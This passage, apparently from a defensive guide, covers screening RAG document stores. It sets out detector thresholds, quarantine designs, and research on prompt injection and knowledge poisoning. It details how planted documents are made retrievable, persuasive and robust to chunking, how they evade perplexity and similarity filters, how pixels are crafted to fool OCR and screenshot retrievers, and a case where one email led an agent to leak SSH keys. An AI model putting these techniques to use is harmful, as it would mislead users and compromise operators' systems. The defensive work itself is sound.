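
The classifier raised roughly 550 false alarms on the media authority's documents and fewer than 160 on a government collection three times the size. Källman and Sjödahl suggest that the media authority's chunks were harder to classify because they were shorter, averaging 130 tokens against 240. Whatever the cause, a threshold that suited one agency would have produced more false alarms than the other's reviewers could handle.

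They also tried anomaly detection, which looks for chunks whose vectors lie far from the others. It was up to 40 times faster but hardly better than picking chunks at random. On the government documents, one method flagged 23% of the injected prompts and 21% of the harmless chunks. Using anomaly detection to choose which chunks to send to the classifier saved time, but recall fell from 64% to between 13% and 28%.

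The thesis recommends this combination as a compromise between speed and detection. For a document store, the full scan looks like the better choice. Scanning the government collection took 35 minutes on one modest graphics card, and each chunk has to be scanned only once unless the detector changes. That time does not include translation. The classifier could not read Swedish, so Källman and Sjödahl first translated every chunk into English. They warn that an attack in Swedish could get past an English-language classifier and still work on an assistant that understands Swedish.

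### Setting a threshold

Default thresholds and published error rates transfer badly from one collection to another. *PromptShield* (2025) tested Prompt Guard at its default threshold and got much worse results than Meta had reported. Other tests of the same classifier differ even more:

| Test of Prompt Guard | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's own evaluation | 71% | 1% |
| *PromptShield* | 22.8% | 2.9% |
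| *LongPIBench*, four tasks | 2% to 63% | 0% to 4% |
| Rai | 90% | 69% |

Some of the variation may come from how each study counted the classifier's labels, but most of it probably reflects the data. An operator therefore has to set the threshold on local documents:

1. Decide how many alerts the reviewers can handle. If 10,000 documents arrive each month and the reviewers can check 50 alerts, the false positive rate can be at most 0.5%.
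2. Collect several thousand documents believed to be harmless, including manuals, policies and legal texts. *PVDetector* (2026) used 100 harmless queries to keep false positives at or below 1%, but one false alarm in 100 is also compatible with a true rate of 4% or 5%.
3. Run the detector and choose the lowest threshold that stays within the limit. With 5,000 harmless files and a limit of 0.5%, that means no more than 25 flagged files.
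4. Measure recall at that threshold on a separate set of attacks. If it is very low, the operator needs a better detector or more reviewers.
5. Repeat the measurement for each major source and document type, and set separate thresholds where the rates differ widely.

Step 4 can give disappointing results. In *From Detection to Decision*, the detectors caught 0.9% to 12.5% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. The test deliberately mixed several very different datasets, so a detector tuned to one company's files could do better.

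Adding detectors doesn't remove the trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), based on a contest to attack an email assistant, tested its defences on 1,000 real emails from Enron. Individual defences had false positive rates of 0% to 5.7%, but the rate rose to 10% when a flag from any one defence was enough. Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms but misses more attacks, as in the Swedish two-stage test.

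### Blocking, removing a span or quarantine

Blocking keeps a flagged document out of the store without human review. It is quick and takes little work, but a false alarm excludes a legitimate document, and users may not notice it is missing. *From Detection to Decision* concludes that none of the detectors it tested was good enough for automatic blocking at a low false positive rate. Blocking makes more sense for a source the company can do without, such as an anonymous forum, than for its own contracts.

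Removing only the suspicious span keeps the rest of the document. *PISanitizer* (2025) says this approach should remove the injected text, work quickly, and leave the remaining text useful for the task. *Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) tested removal on individual chunks with 17 types of injection and six models. One method used a language model to find the injected text, and another used a small classifier to score each segment and deleted those scoring above 0.5. Removal reduced how often the models followed the injected instructions and preserved most of the legitimate text.

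In a permanent store, however, deletion can introduce errors. An over-defensive detector could delete a step from a safety procedure, leaving the indexed version different from the page, as a bad extraction would. The operator should keep the original, mark where text was removed, and avoid automatic removal in documents where every sentence matters.

Quarantine holds the file outside the searchable store until someone has checked it. The reviewer needs to see the flagged passage beside the rendered page, along with the file's source and the reason for the alert. This is the safest way to handle uncertain cases, but it depends on a manageable number of alerts. Murray warns that frequent false alarms lead people to stop paying attention to a tool. Combining the detector's result with the visibility check can keep the queue short:

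| Finding | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Hidden text that reads like an instruction | Quarantine the file |
| Hidden text with ordinary wording | Index only the human view |
| Visible text that addresses an AI directly | Quarantine the file |
| Visible instructions for people, as in a manual | Index the file and label the chunk |

AWS describes a quarantine built from standard cloud services. Each new file triggers a workflow that first runs the text through a language-identification service. If the service's confidence score is below a threshold such as 85%, the file may contain encoded text, and a language model tries to decode it. A small classifier then examines the result, and suspicious files go to a second storage area for human review. Another version of the design first renders each file and runs OCR on it.

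The guide gives no measurements, so an operator would have to measure how often the language check fails on parts lists, tables of figures and documents in several languages. The design also leaves files that pass the checks in the storage area where they arrived. If the indexing job reads from that area, it could index a file before the checks finish. Copying approved files to a separate area and indexing only from there avoids this.

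### How much damage one email can do

The right level of caution also depends on what the assistant can do. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a 2026 USENIX paper, Chang, Bao and colleagues tested an assistant on a mailbox from the Enron collection. They asked it ten questions that the mailbox's owner might plausibly ask, and planted one malicious email for each question. The assistant used GPT-4o in a team of agents, one of which could run code. In 80% of trials, it ran the attacker's code and sent out the user's SSH keys, which can give access to other computers.

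The same model running as a single agent did this in only 2% to 4% of trials. Chang and colleagues suggest that the division of labour caused the difference. The agent that ran the code received it from another agent, without the email or the user's question.

Across 11 test collections, Chang and colleagues found that malicious text without special preparation was never retrieved for natural questions. The attacker had to add a few words that made the text closely match the question. Such additions tend to look unnatural, so one possible defence is to filter text by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts it. This worked until the researchers adapted the attack, after which the malicious text looked more natural than the genuine documents. Rewording the user's question and masking random words also failed against adapted attacks.

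The study did not test detectors that look for the instruction itself. Its system used GPT-4o, now an old model, and vector search without re-ranking, so the 80% may not apply to current assistants. But only one email had to get through. An operator whose assistant can run code or send messages has good reason to accept more false alarms and to quarantine borderline files that a question-answering tool could safely index.

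## Screening for false statements that contain no instruction

The supplier's price list can falsely state in ordinary black type that a rival's part is under recall. The extracted text then matches the page, so comparing the two reveals nothing. Cleaning and detectors for embedded instructions don't help either, because the text contains no hidden content or instructions. Attackers can also deliver a false statement through a hidden carrier, as Li did with a security certification, but the earlier checks may then catch it.

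In *CleanBase*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted documents in six public collections and ran two instruction detectors over them. DataSentinel caught 81% of the documents that combined several typical injection commands, but only 1.6% of those that paired a question with a false answer. Prompt Guard caught 64% of the false answers on average, but it also flagged 28% of the harmless documents. Its detection rate for false answers varied widely between collections, and was 43% in a set of scientific papers but 0.2% in a set of debating arguments.

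### Being found and being believed

Most research on this problem builds on PoisonedRAG, an attack that Zou and colleagues first described in 2024. To work, a poisoned passage must be retrieved and must then make the model give the false answer. PoisonedRAG uses a separate part of the passage for each purpose. In the simplest version, the part meant for retrieval is a word-for-word copy of the target question, and a short false text follows it. In *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues give the example of a poisoned system that is asked which disease HIV normally causes and answers syphilis instead of AIDS.

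The attack usually plants five documents per question, so that they fill most of the places for retrieved documents in the model's prompt. In Jin and colleagues' tests, it produced the false answer for 88% of target questions on Natural Questions and 97% on HotpotQA, two collections of Wikipedia text, but only 10% on the debating arguments. The planted documents made up fewer than one in 5,000 documents in either Wikipedia collection.

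An attacker who copies PoisonedRAG has to know the target question, plant several documents and begin each one with a conspicuous question. Attacks published in 2025 and 2026 removed these requirements, though few removed all three.

### One passage that argues its case

*DenialRAG* uses a single passage of at most 100 words that names the correct answer and gives a false reason to reject it. Earlier attacks avoided mentioning the correct answer so as not to remind the model of it. For a question about how many episodes the fourth season of *Chicago Fire* has, the passage says 24 and claims that the commonly cited 23, which is correct, comes from old summaries that counted a two-part finale once. Without the denial, the attack's average success rate fell by 17 percentage points.

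Two other attacks in the same comparison are AuthChain, which cites invented experts or institutions, and CorruptRAG, which presents the false answer as a recent update. A reviewer can learn to recognise all three styles of persuasion, but honest corrections and updates are written in much the same way.

The most effective style depends on the model. The denial succeeded in 86% to 94% of trials on Mistral-7B, a small open model, but in only 31% to 44% on GPT-5.5, where the false update succeeded in 69% to 91%. An operator who tests only one style could badly underestimate the risk. These rates may be somewhat too high, because the study counted any response containing the false answer as a success, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it.

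### Attacks that do not need the question

In *MIRAGE*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption that the attacker knows what users will ask. Their attacker starts from a genuine document, such as a medical article, and uses a language model to predict how six kinds of reader, from novice to expert, might ask about it. The attacker then works these ways of asking into a false version of the document and revises it using feedback from their own retriever and language model. The result reads like an ordinary article and contains no list of questions.

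The researchers planted one such document at a time and tested it with real questions that they had kept out of its construction. They ran 1,000 trials on each of three collections, using GPT-4o mini to answer from the five best matches. They report how often the system retrieved the document and how often the answer was false when it did. Multiplying the two gives the overall attack success rate:

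| Collection | Attack | Retrieved | False answer if retrieved | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | PoisonedRAG | 69.6% | 56.3% | 39.2% |
| | MIRAGE | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| Financial reports | PoisonedRAG | 93.1% | 89.5% | 83.3% |
| | MIRAGE | 99.7% | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| Recent events | PoisonedRAG | 99.9% | 54.4% | 54.3% |
| | MIRAGE | 100% | 74.8% | 74.8% |

PoisonedRAG also had to work from guessed questions here, and it still did fairly well. Most of MIRAGE's advantage comes from persuasion.

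On the biomedical papers, giving the model more passages did not dilute the overall effect of a planted document. Raising the number from 5 to 20 made the model less likely to be misled by the document when it was retrieved, but the system also retrieved it more often. The overall rate at which the model was misled was 59% with 5 passages, 59% with 10 and 60% with 20.

The attack's overall success rate falls sharply, to between 16% and 19%, when one document has to falsify many facts at once. The most serious threat is therefore a document that is accurate except for one valuable claim, which is also the hardest kind for a reviewer to spot.

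### What chunking does to planted text

Many early tests used collections of very short documents, which a pipeline stores whole. In longer documents, a chunk boundary can split the planted text. One piece may then resemble the question but lack the false answer, while the other has the answer but is harder to retrieve. *Confundo* warns that operators who test with older attacks may see the attacks fail for this reason and conclude that their systems are safe.

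*Confundo* trains a small language model to write passages that still produce false answers after a RAG system splits them into chunks. During training, the researchers split each passage at a random point and scored it by its more effective piece, so the model learned to write passages in which at least one piece would still work. They tested the passages on questions about the Harry Potter books, using a system that split text into 128-token chunks and gave three to the answering model. A single passage of about 31 words produced the false answer 88% of the time. AuthChain, the best of the older attacks, needed about 115 words and reached 54%. When the researchers left out the training for realistic pipelines, Confundo's rate fell from 88% to 59%.

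Changing the chunk size did not stop the attack. Larger chunks are less likely to cut the passage, but they surround it with more genuine text, and success fell only slightly. Other common measures also had limited effect:

- When users worded the question differently, success fell by 7%, compared with 40% to 50% for the older attacks.
- Re-ranking the retrieved chunks with a second model left it at 78%.
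- Rewording both the question and the retrieved chunks left it at 73%.

An operator who wants to know whether chunking offers any protection should test with long documents, the production chunk size and an attack designed to survive splitting.

### Four signals a detector can use

| Signal | Assumption | Can it catch a single planted passage? | When it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Planted text reads unnaturally | Yes | On arrival |
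| Similarity among documents | The attacker plants several similar documents | No, it needs at least three | On arrival, with access to the whole store |
| Word density | The passage repeats words from the question and answer | Yes | Once someone has asked a question |
| Contradiction | Other sources or the model know the truth | Yes, if they cover the same fact | Usually once someone has asked a question |

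### Perplexity

For a text of N words, perplexity is:

PPL = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(word | the words before it))

A high value means the model assigned the words a low probability. The signal works best against attacks that choose words by calculation, with little regard for whether the text makes sense. In one example from *Confundo*, a passage produced by Joint-GCG, an attack of this kind, scored 94.8, while the Harry Potter text as a whole scored 23.4.

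Passages from *Confundo* itself had an average perplexity of 13.1, because its training rewarded fluent text. They were easier to predict than the genuine books, so a perplexity filter strict enough to remove them would also delete much of the real collection. Chang and colleagues' adapted emails evaded perplexity filtering in the same way. A filter could also flag unusually low perplexity, but standard contract clauses and safety notices are easy to predict too.

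A perplexity check can still catch garbled text with little compute, and it makes some other forms of evasion harder. However, low perplexity is not evidence that a passage is true.

### Similarity among planted documents

Five documents written to give the same false answer to the same question tend to resemble one another. Jin and colleagues use this resemblance to search a whole store before anyone asks a question. Their method, also called CleanBase, has three steps:

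1. Embed every document and link it to the ten documents most similar to it.
2. Keep only the unusually strong links. The threshold is τ = μ + 2.5σ, where μ is the average similarity of the links and σ is their standard deviation. If the average is 0.70 and the standard deviation 0.08, the threshold is 0.90.
3. Flag every group of at least three documents in which each one is linked to all the others. Such a group is called a clique.

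The method caught 94% of the documents planted by the simple version of PoisonedRAG, averaged over the six collections, and flagged 1.9% of the harmless ones. On HotpotQA, removing everything it flagged cut the attack's success rate from 97% to 6%. The method took one minute to screen a collection of about 58,000 financial documents, while Prompt Guard took 13 minutes and DataSentinel took over ten hours.

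Even a low false positive rate means many deletions in a large store. HotpotQA has 5.2 million documents, and the method flagged 4% of the harmless ones, or about 209,000, to catch 495 planted documents. That is too many to review by hand, but Jin and colleagues argue that deleting them does little harm because other documents usually contain the same facts. After the deletions, the system found at least one right document for 80.2% of ordinary HotpotQA questions, down only slightly from 81.0%.

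The loss was greater for questions about documents that at least one tested detector had wrongly flagged. On the scientific papers, the share of these documents that the system could find fell from 100% to 78%. A company's store could lose more documents than Wikipedia, because it is full of near-identical ones such as monthly reports, contract versions and price lists for different regions. These would probably form cliques too, and each document may contain a figure that appears nowhere else. An operator would do better to inspect the documents in a clique more closely than to delete them automatically.

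CleanBase can't detect one or two planted documents, because a clique needs at least three. In a test on financial questions, the simple version of PoisonedRAG succeeded 42% of the time with five documents and 29% with two. CleanBase did not change the 29% rate. It would miss a lone DenialRAG or MIRAGE document for the same reason.

An attacker can also plant several documents and make them less alike. Rewording them with a language model raised the share CleanBase missed from about 6% to 20%. An attacker who knew both the retriever and the detector's embedding model could get 96% of them past CleanBase. Without any defence, this second attack was weaker, succeeding 39% of the time, but CleanBase only reduced that to 37%.

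Even without an adaptive attacker, CleanBase's miss rate depends on the embedding model. It missed 10% of the planted documents in Natural Questions with one model and 93% with another. Operators need to test their chosen embedding model on planted examples.

### Word density

A short passage written to match a question and push an answer repeats their words more often than ordinary text does. Edemacu and colleagues turn this into a score. For each retrieved passage, a small language model first answers the user's question from that passage alone. The filter then counts how often words in the passage match words in the question or the answer, including words with similar meanings, and divides the count by the number of different words in the passage:

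density = matching occurrences / different words

FilterRAG removes passages that score 0.2 or more. It would remove a passage with 10 matches and 25 different words, which scores 0.4, but keep one with 10 matches and 100 different words, which scores 0.1.

With GPT-4o on Natural Questions, the filter cut PoisonedRAG's success from 86% to 3%. Accuracy was 77%, compared with 83% for the same system with no planted text. The threshold is delicate. On MS MARCO, a collection built from web searches, Edemacu and colleagues found:

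| Threshold | Planted share of the remaining passages | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 62.4% |
| 0.2 | 6.5% | 84.0% |
| 0.3 | 23.0% | 76.4% |
| 0.5 | 76.5% | 28.0% |

A second version replaces the fixed threshold with a small classifier that also uses perplexity and other features. It usually kept more of the harmless passages, but the researchers had to train it on labelled examples of the attack.

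The filter judges each passage separately, so it doesn't need several planted documents to work. However, the researchers tested it only on PoisonedRAG, and they made half of the retrieved passages malicious. A density score also favours long texts, so a full-length article with one false claim would probably score low, while a one-sentence answer on a genuine help page could score as high as an attack.

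A simpler filter removes any retrieved document that contains the user's question almost word for word. Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *CamoDocs* that this filter alone kept PoisonedRAG and two similar attacks below 12%, with little effect on ordinary answers. That makes it worth adding, although a company with many question-and-answer pages would need to exempt them.

### Contradiction with other sources

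The most direct test of a false statement is to compare it with something else. Existing defences do this after retrieval, in different ways. RobustRAG answers the question from separate groups of passages and combines the answers by a vote. AstuteRAG has the model weigh the passages against what it already knows. TrustRAG removes tight clusters of passages and those that conflict with the model's knowledge. *DenialRAG* tested all three against its single passage. On Natural Questions, the attack success rates were:

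| Model | No defence | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 89% | 53% | 17% | 77% |
| GPT-5-mini | 79% | 41% | 12% | 68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 36% | 15% | 8% |

Voting gave the most consistent protection because the single planted passage was usually outnumbered. Relying on the model's knowledge worked very well with GPT-5.2 and poorly with the other two models.

Voting fails when most of the passages are planted, so it works best against a single planted document. Similarity checks need at least three, so using both methods covers more cases than using either alone. Both can still fail when the store has only one genuine document on a subject, because a single planted passage can tie the vote without forming a clique.

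The model's own knowledge is a poor reference for private or recent facts. Jung and colleagues tested TrustRAG on NeoQA, a benchmark about fictional events that no model can have learned in training. TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents even though there was no attack, and accuracy fell from 29% to 6%, close to the 3% the model achieved with no documents. Most of what a company stores, such as its prices and procedures, is equally unfamiliar to the model.

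These defences also slow every answer. In Jin and colleagues' tests, an ordinary system took 8 seconds per question and TrustRAG took 20. ReliabilityRAG, which answers from each document separately and looks for disagreement, took 163 seconds.

A pipeline could make a similar comparison once, when a document arrives, by finding the stored documents closest to it and having a model list the facts on which they differ. This might help against attacks like MIRAGE, whose false document starts as a rewrite of a genuine one. However, legitimate updates, such as new price lists, also contradict older documents. The check can show which facts have changed, but someone who knows the subject has to decide which version is right.

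### How the defences compare

The broadest comparison is *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which tested 13 attacks and seven defences on five standard question-answering datasets and ten expanded versions of them. The attacks worked well on the standard datasets but much less well on the expanded ones, so published success rates may overstate what an attacker would achieve elsewhere. None of the defences gave robust protection.

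Jung and colleagues used a different set of seven defences to test an attack designed to avoid the usual signals. Their documents don't contain the question. Each one joins a piece of genuine-sounding text to a piece of false text, and the attacker changes words in the genuine part so that the documents no longer cluster. These are the attack success rates on HotpotQA with Qwen3-8B, an open model:

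| Defence | PoisonedRAG | CamoDocs |
|---|---|---|
| Removing documents that contain the question | 9% | 77% |
| Divide-and-Vote | 62% | 71% |
| RobustRAG | 52% | 64% |
| Anomaly detection on vectors | 64% | 76% |
| Filtering with a language model | 61% | 71% |
| Re-ranking | 63% | 58% |
| TrustRAG | 8% | 23% |

RobustRAG performs poorly here because both attacks planted ten documents per question, enough to win the vote. The two defences that stopped PoisonedRAG relied on detecting patterns that an attacker can avoid.

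CamoDocs had an average success rate of 63% on HotpotQA with the same model, but only 25% on MS MARCO. Changing words to spread the documents apart also damages the text. Even after a step to improve readability, the average perplexity was about 400, and a published sample is close to nonsense. A perplexity filter or a human reviewer would probably notice many of these documents. An attacker who uses one fluent document avoids this problem because there is no cluster to break up.

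### Controlling who can add documents

None of these signals shows whether a statement is true. Operators can instead decide which sources the system will accept as reliable, and on which topics, using three main controls.

One defence is to have the pipeline read only from approved sources that only certain people can add to or edit. This stops an outsider from planting text through an open wiki or a new website. It also excludes useful material from other sources, which may provide most of the value of an assistant that answers questions about recent events or competitors' products. Manual approval also takes time, and the store is out of date until it happens.

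A digital signature lets the pipeline confirm who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since. Many ordinary invoices, manuals and web pages have no signature, so a rule requiring signatures would exclude them. A signed file can also contain false statements, because its issuer may be dishonest or mistaken.

The pipeline can accept documents from many sources and record a trust level with each chunk. The assistant can then prefer internal policies to forum posts, or refuse to state a safety fact that only a low-trust source supports. This keeps more coverage than accepting only trusted sources, but someone has to assign and maintain the levels. An accurate report that first appears on a minor website will also count for less than it should.

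A file's trust level has to come from how the file arrived, not from its text, because attackers can write text to look authoritative. AuthChain does this with invented institutions, and DenialRAG does it with references to official records. The route can also mislead, for example when an employee saves an outside attachment to a shared drive. The pipeline should therefore keep the original sender in the metadata or treat files of unknown origin as outside documents.

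Trust in a source works better when it is limited to particular subjects. The supplier is a good source for its own prices but not for recalls of a rival's parts. A rule that accepts recall notices only from the manufacturer or a regulator would block the false claim in the price list, however well written it was. Voting can also count independent sources instead of documents, so that ten pages from one website get one vote. An attacker would then need to control several sources.

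A compromised trusted source defeats most of these controls because its files arrive by the approved route with valid signatures and a high trust level. The assistant may also prefer them to correct information from elsewhere. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* cites a result in which an insider with valid credentials defeated provenance checks this way. Site owners may also poison their own pages to stop scraping. When a test homepage included hidden text from *Confundo*, a RAG system answered only 2 of the 40 questions it had previously answered correctly.

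The operator should therefore screen even highly trusted documents. For facts where an error would be seriously harmful, such as bank details, dosages or safety limits, the operator can require confirmation from a second source with separate credentials, or from the person responsible for the subject. Confirming every document this way would be too slow, but most stores contain relatively few such facts.

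## When a model does the extraction

Rendering a page and reading the image keeps out most hidden text. Many pipelines now do this reading with a vision-language model, a language model that accepts images. Other pipelines use a language model to summarise each chunk, fill in its metadata, or list the products and companies it mentions and how they are related.

Conventional extractors look characters up in a file or a font. A model predicts text, so it can misread a word, follow an instruction on the page, or copy that instruction into its output. The pipeline then stores the output as if it were the source, and the model that later answers questions can't distinguish the two.

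### Errors on harmless pages

Models make extraction errors even without an attacker. Bakhtiari, Bashiri and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial-Instruction*, ran Dots.OCR, a vision-language model that converts pages to text, on 906 public technical documents from Panasonic. It had problems on 291 of 7,525 pages (3.9%), and tables caused 236 of them. At that rate, a company that takes in 10,000 pages a month would have problems on nearly 390 of them, and an attack that only made a page unreadable would be hard to distinguish from these ordinary errors.

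Fluent but wrong text is harder to notice than a page the model failed to process. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 systems on transcribing 1,455 single-page documents in which about 5% of the characters had been altered. A vision-language model will often transcribe the misspelling "prbolem" as "problem". Of the errors that the OCR model olmOCR made on scrambled English words, 59% were silent corrections of this kind. Two traditional OCR programs, Tesseract and docTR, made no such corrections, and neither did Gemini 3 Flash.

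The errors also spread to unaltered words. Qwen3-VL-4B misread 0.4% of words on the original pages, but 2.9% of the unaltered words on pages with scrambled ones. In a separate test on single words, it corrected 8% to 10% of scrambled words with four to six letters and none with eight or more. A short product name that resembles an ordinary word is therefore a good test case for an operator's own documents.

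### Pixels crafted to be misread

Many companies stamp "confidential" across their pages, so a watermark attracts little attention. In *When Watermarks Turn Adversarial*, Han, Dang and colleagues (2026) changed only the pixels inside the letters of a repeated watermark, which covered about 8% of the page. Fifteen volunteers rated all the original text readable about 98% of the time, almost the same as with an ordinary watermark.

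The models did far worse. Qwen2.5-VL failed on 97% of the questions it had answered correctly from clean pages, and InternVL2.5 failed on 72%. An ordinary watermark made them fail on only 4% and 9%, respectively. The attack also garbled most of the text that MinerU2.5, a document parser, extracted from 1,651 pages. Much of the damage came from the parser's first stage, which divides the page into regions and decides how to read each one. When the researchers gave the parser the clean page's layout, it recovered most of the text from the attacked page.

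This attack requires access to the internals of a vision model, which are public for open models. The altered pages often worked on related models too. However, the attack can only destroy text, so it could garble a price list but not insert a false price of the attacker's choice. The forged pages in *Counterfeit Answers* (2025) do control specific answers, but Han and colleagues note that this method is designed for questions known in advance.

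Attackers who see only the transcript have a harder task. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to corrupt DeepSeek-OCR's output with up to 181 queries per page. None of the nine pages in their pilot met their strict threshold for success, and they never got the model to write a phrase they had chosen. They did cause some severe failures on demonstration pages. One transcript grew from 7,775 to 27,411 characters as the model repeated itself and printed parts of its own prompt, and another shrank from 4,182 to 1,151. A program can check for these signs by comparing the transcript's length with the amount of text on the page, counting repeated phrases and searching for pieces of the prompt.

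Resizing can also change what a model reads. *Counterfeit Answers* describes earlier attacks in which altered pixels take effect only after software resizes the image. A reviewer investigating a strange transcript should view the image at the size the model received.

Operators can find test images in *VACoT* (2025), which collected 1,241 images of text, including known failures of vision models, and removed those that both GPT-5 and Qwen2.5-VL-72B read correctly. The remaining images, about 200, formed the basis of a 100-question benchmark. For forms and receipts, *Robustness Evaluation of OCR-based Visual Document Understanding under Multi-Modal Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen Tien and Le, 2025) found that the most damaging attacks altered whole lines or combined changes to the pixels, the text and the boxes that mark its position.

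### Visible text that steers the transcriber

An instruction in ordinary black type survives rendering. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, put commands into 191 documents and gave six models each document as text and as page images, along with a question about it. One command told the model to add a marker after its answer. Another told it to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. The table shows how often four of the models complied:

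| Model | Add a marker: text | Add a marker: image | Replace the answer: text | Replace the answer: image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74% | 5% | 99% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 94% | 47% | 31% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 78% | 0% | 30% | 1% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Images helped in every case, though not always by much. A pipeline that stores a transcript loses most of this benefit, because the command becomes text again. In a test on 89 documents, Qwen followed commands to add a marker or reformat the answer 71% of the time when it read the original text and 1% when it read page images. The rate rose to 42% when it read an OCR transcript of those same images, even though the transcript contained recognition errors.

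The researchers also asked models to copy the passage containing the command word for word. Gemini copied it correctly from images in 91% to 98% of cases, depending on the command. Accurate copying therefore puts the embedded instruction into the store. A model may also follow the instruction and store something else. When Qwen received the replacement command as text, it obeyed in 89 of 90 cases instead of copying the passage. This is a particular risk for pipelines that use a language model to clean or summarise text that another program has extracted.

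For these reasons, the operator should run instruction detectors on the model's output as well as on the file's own text. Lowering the image resolution is a poor substitute. Qwen followed fewer commands in low-resolution images, but it also answered ordinary questions less accurately.

### Retrievers that index screenshots

Some systems skip the transcript and embed a picture of each page. They search those embeddings and give the matching pictures to a vision-language model. An attacker can alter a page's pixels to make it match questions unrelated to its visible content.

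In *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025) added one altered page to a collection of about 1.2 million Wikipedia screenshots. They optimised the page on one set of questions and tested it on 3,610 others. The page reached the top ten results for 41.9% of the new questions with the DSE retriever and 26.4% with ColPali. When they targeted small groups of similar questions known in advance, the page ranked first every time.

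The broad attack left visible damage, such as blur or specks of colour. The narrow attack could reach the top five results with much smaller changes, or with changes only to a thin border around the page. An operator could spot the broad attack in the retrieval logs, since few legitimate pages match hundreds of unrelated questions, but a page aimed at ten questions would not stand out there.

The attacker needs the retriever's weights, which are public for both models. Success also depends on the target collection. A page optimised on Wikipedia questions reached DSE's top five for 69% of questions in another collection but for only 1% in a collection of French documents.

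To succeed, a planted page must be retrieved and then make the model give the attacker's chosen reply. Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025), in *One Pic is All it Takes*, optimised a single image to do both. When the attacker had access to the models, the attack worked whether it targeted one question or every question. Without that access, several methods still worked against specific questions, but the attack on every question failed. The experiments used small open models, and the retriever normally returned only one page, so a planted page that ranked first was the only one the model received.

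### How one altered sentence spreads through a graph

Graph-based RAG, often called GraphRAG, uses a language model to turn documents into a network of facts. The model reads each chunk and extracts entities, such as products, and the relations between them. The system merges these into one graph, groups closely connected entities, and has the model write a summary of each group. It answers questions from the relations and summaries, and in some designs also from the original chunks.

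Suppose a maintenance manual contains the sentence "Pump P7 uses seal S2", and the model extracts the relation P7 → uses → S2. Other documents correctly state that S2 needs replacing every six months and dissolves in acid, while S4 lasts five years and resists acid. An attacker changes "S2" to "S4" in the manual, so the graph now contains P7 → uses → S4:

| Question | Correct answer | Answer after the edit |
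|---|---|---|
| Which seal does P7 need? | S2 | S4 |
| How often does its seal need replacing? | Every six months | Every five years |
| Will its seal withstand acid? | No | Yes |

The system derives the second and third false answers from one false relation and true statements about S4. No document contains either answer, so a search for passages that state them would find nothing. The summary of the group that includes P7 may also repeat the error, in wording that no longer matches the manual.

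In ordinary RAG, model-written summaries and metadata can also make a malicious line look official. If a price list contains an instruction to label it "approved by procurement" and the model complies, a later filter may treat the file as trusted. Setting the trust level by how the file arrived avoids this.

### Attacks that add text to a graph

*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) began by testing PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants a false answer to each target question. The attack was less effective on a graph because the extracting model sometimes dropped the planted claim, and because the retriever favoured entities with many connections, which a newly invented fact lacks.

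The GragPoison attack plants false relations instead of false answers. For example, questions about detecting and mitigating the Stuxnet malware both depend on which technique it uses. An attacker can mislead the system on both by planting a text that says Stuxnet has switched techniques. More planted texts connect the new technique to other entities so that it looks well established. The attacker knows the target questions but can't see the documents or the graph.

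The researchers tested both attacks on four sets of about 300 questions each, with GPT-4o-mini building the graph and answering. They counted any wrong answer as a success:

| Questions | PoisonedRAG on ordinary RAG | PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG | GragPoison on GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |
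| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% |

Ordinary mistakes by the system don't explain these rates, because GragPoison still succeeded 74% to 95% of the time when it had to produce one particular wrong answer. Each false relation affected two to three questions on average.

Rewording the user's question lowered the attack's success rate by at most 3 percentage points. Perplexity was nearly useless for detecting text written by GPT-4o. The best defence was to label each passage with a trust score, 3 out of 5 for questionable sources and 5 out of 5 for clean ones. This cut the success rate on the general knowledge questions from 89.2% to 45.7%, but it assumes the operator already knows which sources are questionable. The score was also part of the passage's text, so an attacker could add their own.

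The attack usually combines a dated announcement that an established fact has changed with several new relations that all support the change, and a reviewer can look for this pattern. As with other suspected false updates, a match is a reason to check the source rather than delete the text. *KEPo* (2026) describes another attack that forges a history of how knowledge evolved.

### Attacks that edit existing text

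*A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the attacker can't add documents but can make small edits to existing ones, as on Wikipedia. Its targeted attack rewrites the few passages that matter most to a chosen question. The attack succeeded 89.5% to 93.1% of the time on three long texts. On *The Little Prince*, it changed 155 of 94,496 words on average, and as few as 48.

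Their second attack damages the whole graph. The extracting model relies on pronouns and repeated names to recognise that two sentences concern the same thing. If an edit replaces a clear reference with a vague one, the model may create two entities instead of one, which breaks the connections between facts. Changing 60 of the 134,072 words in a Wikipedia article on the Russo-Ukrainian war cut accuracy from 95% to 50%. Replacing words with synonyms, without targeting references, only lowered it to 85%. These figures are rough because the researchers used only 20 to 30 questions per text, but the drop to 50% is too large to be explained by the small sample.

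The detectors tested caught between 4% and 12% of the edits. Each edited sentence still reads normally, so a detector that checks one passage at a time has little to detect. Comparing a new graph with the previous one could reveal the damage, because only 28% of the original relations survived the 60-word edit. The operator would first need to rebuild the graph several times from unchanged text to measure normal variation, since a model may extract somewhat different relations on each run.

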